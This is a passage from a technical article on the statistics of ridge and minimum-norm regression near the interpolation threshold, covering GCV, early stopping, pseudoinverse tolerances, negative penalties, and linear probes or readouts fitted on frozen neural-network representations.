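But a finite limit can still be a poor estimate. If one tiny singular value s₁ dominates both sums, s₁ cancels and GCV is about n(u₁ᵀy)². Making s₁ ten times smaller then raises the actual error about a hundredfold but barely changes GCV.

GCV is also noisy just below the threshold. With p = 1,000 and n = 1,010, the unpenalised residuals occupy only ten dimensions, so under Gaussian noise GCV at λ = 0 has a standard deviation of about 45% of its mean. A search grid that starts at a clearly positive λ avoids both problems and raises test error little unless the labels are almost free of noise.

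The best penalty can also be estimated directly, which *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) does with a fixed-point iteration. In its simulations, the resulting penalty was near-optimal over a wide range of p/n at moderate to high noise, and it performed better than the penalty obtained by plugging estimates into the signal-to-noise formula.

### Early stopping

Gradient descent from b = 0 reaches the minimum-norm fit only in the limit. After k steps of size t, the factor along a direction with singular value s is

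(1 − (1 − ts²)ᵏ)/s

instead of 1/s. For large s the two are almost equal. For small s the factor is about kts, which goes to zero with s just as the ridge factor s/(nλ) does. Matching these two expressions gives

λ ≈ 1/(nkt)

so each doubling of the training time roughly halves the equivalent penalty. The match isn't exact in between. Where s² = nλ, ridge recovers half the signal and gradient descent about 63%. Hastie and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ali and others that proves a tight coupling between the two methods.

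At the threshold, early stopping has only slightly higher error than tuned ridge. In Nakkiran's set-up with n = p = 1,000, integrating the gradient-descent factor over the Marchenko–Pastur law gives an excess risk of about 0.098 at the best stopping time, compared with 0.095 for tuned ridge. With the step size set to one over the largest squared singular value, that stopping time is about 240 steps, while the weakest direction typically takes more than ten million steps to converge. Someone who trains for a few thousand steps will therefore see a much lower peak than the exact solution gives, even if they didn't intend to regularise.

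When features differ in scale, stopping at the first minimum of the validation curve can miss a later, lower one. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) describes a result by Heckel and Yilmaz in which the risk over training time is a sum of several bias-variance trade-offs, one for each group of features. The test error can therefore fall, rise and fall again during training.

### Cutoffs in pseudoinverse software

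Pseudoinverse routines usually treat singular values below a tolerance as zero. Dropping a direction with singular value s removes its noise, σ²/s², but also its signal, which averages ‖β‖²/p. This lowers the average error when s² is below pσ²/‖β‖², which is also the best ridge penalty τ. In the running example at n = p = 1,000, the best cutoff drops about 64 directions and gives an excess risk of about 0.122. That is worse than ridge or early stopping, because a hard cutoff keeps directions just above the threshold without shrinking them and discards those just below it.

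Ridge has this advantage because the signal is evenly spread. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) gives the exact condition in the proportional limit: ridge is optimal among continuous filters only if each nonzero eigenvalue of Σ has a share of the signal that matches its frequency. Otherwise no λ attains the best possible risk. For instance, if β has no component along the weak directions, dropping them loses no signal.

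Default tolerances are much smaller than the best cutoff, and their effect depends on numerical precision. A common default multiplies the largest singular value by machine precision and by the larger of n and p. Machine precision is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision. For n = p = 1,000 independent features, the double-precision tolerance is about 10⁻¹¹, far below the typical smallest singular value of 0.017. The single-precision tolerance is about 0.0075, and by Edelman's formula the smallest singular value falls below it in about 23% of training sets.

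The number of dropped directions grows as n². At n = p = 10,000, the default single-precision cutoff removes about 15 of them. Ignoring rounding errors, this lowers the typical noise-induced error from tens of thousands of times σ² to about 270σ².

Badly scaled features can raise the tolerance because it is relative to the largest singular value. If one of the 1,000 features has a mean of 1,000 and isn't centred, the largest singular value rises from about 63 to about 32,000, and the single-precision default then drops roughly 76 directions at n = p.

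A cutoff can also move the peak to the sample size that equals the number of directions it keeps. For example, with 500 features of unit variance and 500 with standard deviation 10⁻⁵, the unpenalised error in double precision peaks at n = 500, where the unit-variance features reach full rank, and again at n = 1,000. The default cutoff in single precision discards the low-variance directions, so only the peak at n = 500 remains.

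### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Far beyond the threshold, a positive penalty can be useless. In *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018) predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 liver genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation clearly favoured a positive penalty, and the cross-validation curves looked similar with 75. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements and close to the best for four others.

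They reproduced this with 64 simulated samples in which all features correlate positively and have equal coefficients, so the signal lies entirely along the direction of greatest variance. The best penalty was negative from about 600 features onwards, and at 1,000 features it was nλ = −150.

The many weak directions in the data already act as a ridge penalty. Kobak and colleagues prove this by adding q columns of independent random numbers with variance τ/q to X. As q grows, the inner products between samples approach XXᵀ + τI, so the minimum-norm fit's coefficients on the original features approach the ridge coefficients with nλ = τ. If this implicit penalty is too strong for the signal, a negative λ cancels part of it.

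Freeman (2025) finds a related effect in *Shrinkage to Infinity*. When p/n grows without limit and the feature variances are very unequal, multiplying the whole minimum-norm fit by a constant above one can lower the error.

None of this applies at the threshold. For n ≥ p and full rank, a small penalty increases the error from bias in proportion to λ² but reduces the error from noise in proportion to λ. So if the labels are noisy, some positive penalty always beats no penalty, for any β and any covariance. Kobak and colleagues credit this result to Hoerl and Kennard, who introduced ridge regression in 1970. The error from noise falls fastest near n = p, because its rate of decrease depends on the sum of 1/sₖ⁴.

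In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove that the best penalty in the proportional limit is never negative for p < n when training and test data follow the same distribution. If the true coefficients change between training and testing, a negative penalty can be best even when p < n.

At n = p there is also no room for a negative penalty. The factor s/(s² + nλ) blows up if −nλ equals a squared singular value, so −nλ has to stay below the smallest one. In the simulation with 64 samples and 1,000 features, the weak directions keep every squared singular value above roughly 550, so nλ = −150 is safe. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 independent features, the smallest is typically about 0.0003, and nλ = −150 would reverse the sign of the fit along roughly a quarter of the directions.

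## Fitting a new readout on fixed learned representations

A common way to reuse a trained neural network is to freeze it and fit a new last layer. The frozen part turns each input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the new layer, called the readout, predicts the target as a linear function of those numbers. Researchers call the readout a linear probe when they fit it to find out what information a representation contains. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) write the whole network as Wφ(x), where the encoder φ computes the representation and the matrix W is the readout. They chose this split because fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers all end in a linear layer.

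Freezing the network fixes φ, so fitting W by least squares is ordinary linear regression on an n × p feature matrix, where n is the number of labelled inputs and p is the width of the representation. The threshold is at n = p regardless of the number of outputs, or at n = p + 1 with an intercept. If some units duplicate others or never activate, the rank of the feature matrix replaces p in both cases.

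### A readout with 768 features

Many mid-sized transformers have representations of width 768. The table applies the exact averages for Gaussian features to an unregularised readout of that width. It also shows the resulting R² (the share of the label's variance that the readout explains on new data) for two representations. The best possible linear readout leaves 10% of the variance unexplained with the first and 1% with the second. The rows with n below 768 assume whitened features.

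| n | Noise-induced error | R² (10% unexplained) | R² (1% unexplained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 1.0σ² | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 700 | 10.4σ² | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| 800 | 24.8σ² | −1.58 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 3.3σ² | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 3,000 | 0.34σ² | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The mean error is infinite when n is 767, 768 or 769. At n = 768, the largest term in the error has a median of about 2,600σ².

Here σ² covers everything the best linear readout leaves unexplained, including label errors, information the network has discarded, and information the representation contains only in nonlinear form. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) shows why label noise is indistinguishable from a more complicated target in regression. If each representation gets one extra feature, equal to √t times that sample's residual and with a true coefficient of 1/√t, the label becomes an exact linear function of the features.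 As t shrinks to zero, the extra feature's effect on ridge regression vanishes, and the fit converges to the fit on the original noisy problem.

A better representation therefore has a smaller σ², which lowers the whole noise-induced curve in proportion. The peak stays at n = 768 unless the rank also changes.

For n ≥ p + 2 and jointly Gaussian features and labels, the average test error is

σ²(n − 1)/(n − 1 − p)

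whatever the feature covariance. It follows that the readout does worse on average than always predicting the mean label if the best possible R² is below p/(n − 1). With 768 features and 1,000 samples, that limit is 0.77. A representation from which a linear map could explain three quarters of the variance would get an average R² of about −0.08.

### The readout needs data that the network has not seen

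Like Holzmüller's bound, the theorems apply only if the feature map is independent of the samples used to fit the readout. Refitting the readout on the network's own training set violates this condition because the encoder already depends on those labels.

In an extreme case, suppose a network with a single output and readout w fits all its training labels exactly, including the wrong ones. Then y = Xw on the training set, so the new regression has no noise. With n ≥ p of those samples and full rank, least squares returns w. With n < p, it returns the projection of w onto the row space, which is never longer than w. The coefficient norm therefore has no peak at n = p, however noisy the labels were.

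The label errors still affect predictions, because they shaped the encoder. For n ≥ p, the refitted readout has the same error on new inputs as the original network. The readout's training residuals are zero, so for n > p generalised cross-validation (GCV) wrongly estimates its test error as zero.

Pretraining the network on the same inputs is less of a problem if it never saw their labels, because the label noise remains independent of the features. The formula for the noise-induced error on a fixed training set still holds, but the singular values may differ from those of fresh data.

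Chou and colleagues fit their probes on the same training split as the network. They compare the accuracy of a regularised probe with that of the network's own readout and interpret a gap as a sign that the readout is poorly calibrated. In one case, a network trained on a small sample of handwritten digits improves in test accuracy long after it improves in training accuracy. They attribute the delay to an unusual training set-up that makes the representation worse early on and misaligns the readout. Their test accuracies are valid because the test inputs are new. But a probe fitted on fresh labelled data might do better, since the encoder may separate the classes more cleanly on its training inputs than on others.

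The simplest safeguard is to split the labelled data into three parts and use one for training the network, one for fitting the readout and one for testing.

### Learning curves on trained image networks

In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) compared the Gaussian theory with readouts on trained features. They trained a three-layer network on all 70,000 images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, to distinguish garments worn above the waist from those worn below it. They then removed the last layer, leaving 2,352 features, and fitted a new readout on random subsets with almost no penalty. In their normalisation, the penalty adds about 0.024‖b‖² to the sum of squared errors.

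To predict the curves, they replaced the features with Gaussian ones that had the same covariance and the same correlation with the label, both estimated from all 70,000 images. The predicted training and test errors closely matched the measured errors at several stages of training. With such a small penalty, test error was highest where the linear system became invertible.

Training also made features redundant, reducing their rank from full at the start to 380 after 200 epochs (passes through the data). By the rank rule, the test error of an unregularised readout on the final features should peak near n = 380 instead of n = 2,352.

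The network had been trained on every image in this experiment. The theory can still describe the result because the subsets were drawn at random from a fixed pool of images with fixed features. But the pool then serves as the population, so the curves describe errors on the network's training images, which may be lower than errors on new ones. The predictions also became less accurate as n approached the size of the pool. Pesce and colleagues' results on raw pixels and wavelet features showed that such agreement isn't guaranteed for other features.

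GCV needs only the training sample, whereas Loureiro and colleagues needed the whole dataset to estimate the covariance. Wei and colleagues tested GCV on much larger networks, using residual networks, a standard design for image recognition. Their main features were the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its parameters, which gives millions of features per image. They varied the sample size and the ridge penalty.

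More than 90% of the GCV predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between predicted and measured error was 0.996 for a pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.999 for a pretrained ResNet-50 on Flowers-102. The lowest of the five correlations was 0.979. A predictor based on the coefficient norm correlated negatively with the measured error in all five cases.

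These regressions have millions of features, which puts them far beyond the threshold. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to readouts. Wei and colleagues applied GCV to the last-layer activations of pretrained networks, with sample sizes on both sides of n = p, and report that it continued to perform well.

Someone could easily end up near the threshold by accident. For example, Wei and colleagues had 2,040 images from Flowers-102, and the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. For an unregularised readout fitted to all those images, the Gaussian formula gives an average noise-induced error of about 291σ².

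### Why GCV works, and where the proof stops

Wei and colleagues prove that GCV is accurate whenever the features obey a local form of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Take ridge regression with the training loss averaged over samples, and let a₁, …, a_p be the eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix Σ. Define κ as the positive solution of

1 = λ/κ + (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ/(κ + aᵢ)

Under the law, λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ is close to κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, where Σ̂ is the estimate of Σ from the training data. Shrinkage with penalty λ on the sample therefore acts like shrinkage with a larger penalty κ on the population. The approximation has to hold both on average over eigenvalues and along any fixed direction.

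If it does, the ratio of test error to training error is about (κ/λ)². GCV estimates this ratio from the singular values of X and multiplies the training error by the estimate. For whitened features with n = p and λ = 0.01, κ is about 0.105, so the test error is about 110 times the training error. One can therefore infer almost nothing about the readout's quality from a small training error without knowing this ratio.

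With features and labels scaled to have mean square at most 1, the proved error bound is roughly 1/(λ√n). It grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so it gives no guarantee for an unpenalised readout at the threshold. Mathematicians have proved the law itself for linear transforms of independent variables, but not for the representations of trained networks. Wei and colleagues therefore checked one of its consequences, that two quantities computable from the data should trace the same curve at every sample size. They found that the curves nearly coincided.

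They also found that the eigenvalues of the pretrained features decayed more slowly than those of a randomly initialised network, so pretraining did not make the data lower-dimensional. But it made the target easier to express in the leading directions, which more than compensated for the slower decay. The fall in rank that Loureiro and colleagues saw probably has to do with their simpler task, since they trained the network and then the readout on the same two-class problem.

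### Choosing how much of the representation to keep

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, treat the number of features as a choice. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Take a set of unlabelled inputs with p features and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Keep the first m.
2. Take n separate labelled inputs, project them onto those m components, and fit the labels by least squares.

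The features are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, which has a larger variance a. In the proportional limit, the variance of the fit follows the earlier formula for independent Gaussian features, with m in place of p and an effective noise in place of σ². The effective noise is σ² plus the part of the signal in the discarded components that the kept ones cannot predict. The variance diverges at m = n, so the threshold depends on the number of components kept, not on the original width. Simulations matched the theory closely.

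With unlimited unlabelled data from the same distribution, their formulas for m < n reduce to

test error = (σ² + D)/(1 − m/n)

where D is the variance of the signal in the discarded components. Dropping a component raises the numerator and also raises the denominator.

For example, suppose p = 768, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 1/9, and the strong direction has variance 5 and carries three quarters of ‖β‖². With 500 labelled samples, the test error is about 0.36 with one component, 10 with 490 components and 0.51 with all 768. With 3,000 labelled samples, it is still 0.36 with one component but 0.15 with all 768.

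Once n exceeds p in this example, the test error either rises or falls over the whole range of m, so no intermediate size is best. It is then best to keep everything if there are more than about 1,110 labelled samples, and only the strong component if there are fewer.

With limited unlabelled data, the first principal component may not point along the strong direction. In the proportional limit, it carries information about that direction only if the number of unlabelled inputs exceeds p/(a − 1)². With p = 768, this threshold is 48 inputs for a = 5 and 768 inputs for a = 2. With a = 5 and 768 unlabelled inputs, the squared cosine between the first principal component and the strong direction is 0.75.

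Njaradi and colleagues describe three regimes for a target that lies along the strong direction. With few labelled and few unlabelled inputs, keeping nearly all components is best, because the estimated components are unreliable. With many unlabelled and few labelled inputs, strong compression is best. With many labelled inputs, little compression is needed. Over a broad range of sample sizes, one more unlabelled input reduces the error more than one more labelled input.

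The peak at m = n depends on computing the components from separate data. Suppose there are 5,000 independent features of unit variance and 500 labelled samples. The smallest singular value of the feature matrix is about 48. Computing the components from those same samples and keeping 500 leaves the singular values unchanged, so the test error doesn't diverge. If the 500 components come from other data, the projected matrix is a random square matrix, and its smallest singular value is typically about 0.02.

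Njaradi and colleagues tested whether the predictions extend to learned representations by training autoencoders with narrow middle layers and comparing the best width of that layer with the theory. On a problem with 200 features, the width with the lowest test error differed from the predicted width by an average of 9% of the number of features for linear autoencoders and 19% for nonlinear ones. Simulations of the procedure the theory describes differed by 8%, so the linear autoencoders matched the prediction almost as closely as the simulations did.

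### Probes on language-model checkpoints

Njaradi and colleagues also probed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used the training step as a stand-in for the amount of unlabelled data. At each checkpoint they computed principal components from representations of pretraining text, projected the representations of labelled sentences onto the first m components, and trained a linear probe on the result. The main task was SST-2, in which sentences from film reviews are classified as positive or negative.

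With 2,000 labelled sentences, checkpoints from later in training did best with fewer components (smaller m). With the full set of 67,349 sentences, accuracy rose steadily with m, so little or no compression was best. With only about 100 sentences, the best m was large again but varied between runs. Choosing m for each case did at least as well as using the full representation.

The pattern was similar on nine language tasks and for models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The theory also predicts that fewer components work best when labels are noisier, so Njaradi and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones. When the components were computed from the labelled task data, replacing 80% of the labels lowered the average best m from 185 to 99 for the smaller model, which has 512 features, and from 321 to 147 for the larger one. On one task, WNLI, the best m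 rose, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to the task having only 634 training examples.

These experiments support the predicted direction of the best m but are weaker evidence about the divergence at m = n, which Njaradi and colleagues show in theory and in simulations with Gaussian data. They chose m for the language models mainly by accuracy, which cannot diverge. The pretraining text also differed from the labelled sentences in content and length, so the components did not come from the same distribution as the task data.

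### What changes for classification

A linear classifier interpolates ±1 labels when it predicts the correct sign for every training sample. For random labels, this is possible up to about n = 2p, a result that Gerace and colleagues credit to Cover. If the features are redundant, their rank replaces p, as in least squares.

The probability that a linear function without an intercept can separate n randomly labelled samples exactly equals the probability of getting at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. This requires only that the feature vectors of every set of p samples be linearly independent. At n = 2p, the probability is exactly one half, because 2p − 1 tosses are as likely to give at most p − 1 heads as at least p heads. For p = 768, the probability falls from about 95% at n = 1,472 to 50% at n = 1,536 and about 5% at n = 1,600.

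The relevant threshold depends on the training loss. If the readout is fitted to ±1 labels by least squares, test error still peaks at n = p. With logistic loss and no penalty, minimizing the loss drives the coefficient norm to infinity whenever the samples are separable, because scaling up a separating solution always reduces the loss. If a penalty is included and shrinks to zero, the direction of the fit converges to the separator with the widest margin.

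Real labels are easier to separate than random ones, so the threshold for a useful representation is usually above 2p. The threshold also changes as the network trains. Loureiro and colleagues fitted logistic readouts to features from a network trained on artificial images, and the samples stayed separable up to a larger n after 200 epochs than after 50.

The least-squares peak also looks milder in classification error, because that error is bounded. If the prediction and the true linear signal are jointly Gaussian with correlation c, the share of wrong signs is arccos(c)/π, a formula given by Loureiro and colleagues. In the 768-feature example with 10% of the variance unexplained, this is about 33% at n = 800, 17% at n = 1,000 and 6% at n = 3,000. The readout therefore gets two thirds of the signs right at n = 800, even though R² is −1.58. From n = 800 to n = 3,000, the noise-induced squared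 error falls by a factor of 72, but the share of wrong signs falls only by a factor of about five.

The Gaussian theory is also less reliable for classification, as Wen and colleagues' experiments suggested. Loureiro and colleagues found a clear mismatch between predicted and measured classification error on their Fashion-MNIST features, even though the squared error agreed. Their predictions for logistic regression also failed on CIFAR-10 photographs, although they worked on images generated by a network trained on the same photographs.

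### When a good representation looks poor

Researchers often compare representations by fitting a readout to each with the same labelled data. If the widths differ, the result can depend mostly on how close each width is to n, the number of labelled samples. Suppose one representation has 768 features and a best possible R² of 0.90, and another has 128 features and a best possible R² of 0.70. With 1,000 labelled samples and no penalty, the average test R² is 0.57 for the first and 0.66 for the second. With 3,000 samples, the averages are 0.87 and 0.69. The ranking reverses at about 1,090 samples.

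A badly chosen penalty can give misleading results even when n is far from p. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed DINOv3-B/16, an image model with 768 features, for the positions of people and animals in synthetic scenes. They fitted the probes on 5,000 images, about 6.5 per feature. With a fixed ridge penalty, the average R² was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network reached 0.66. Much of the apparent advantage of pretraining arose because the fixed penalty had shrunk the random network's low-variance features too much.

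Differences between the training and test inputs can have a similar effect. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on the same kinds of scene in another. R² fell as low as −58.8 because the two styles gave features of different scale. After they rescaled the probe's output using half of the new images, the pretrained network had an R² of 0.16 for transfer in one direction between the styles and 0.31 in the other, so the information had partly carried over despite the low original scores.

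Several checks help to tell a poor readout from a poor representation:

- **Plot held-out error against n.** Refit on random subsets, with sizes spaced closely around the rank of the features, and plot medians. A peak there points to the readout. An error that stays high well past the rank suggests that the linear information is missing.
- **Plot the coefficient norm too.** It should rise and fall with the error if small singular values are the cause. A rising norm alone is no warning. On an untrained ResNet-18, Wei and colleagues saw the norm grow faster than √n while test error fell.
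- **Tune the penalty separately for each representation.** In the 768-feature example with n = 800 and 10% of the variance unexplained, the best ridge penalty raises R² from −1.58 to about 0.66.
- **Estimate σ² from the training residuals.** For n > p without a penalty, divide their sum of squares by n − p. With 1,000 samples and 768 features, this estimate has a standard error of about 9% under Gaussian noise. It could show that a readout with a test R² of 0.57 sits on a representation with a best possible R² of about 0.90.
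- **Compare GCV with the held-out error.** In the same example, GCV without a penalty averages 0.431 and the true average test error is 0.432. If GCV is far too low, the network may have trained on the readout data, or the test inputs may come from a different distribution.

A high R² also does not show that training organised the representation around the target, because a random network with enough features can support an accurate readout of almost any smooth target. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two random numbers through a fixed layer of 256 random cosines and then through an untrained network. A linear readout recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network had about 100 output features.

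They therefore recommend also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the representation's variance the probed quantities explain. For DINOv3-B/16 on the synthetic scenes, this share was 0.18 after pretraining and 0.02 with random weights.
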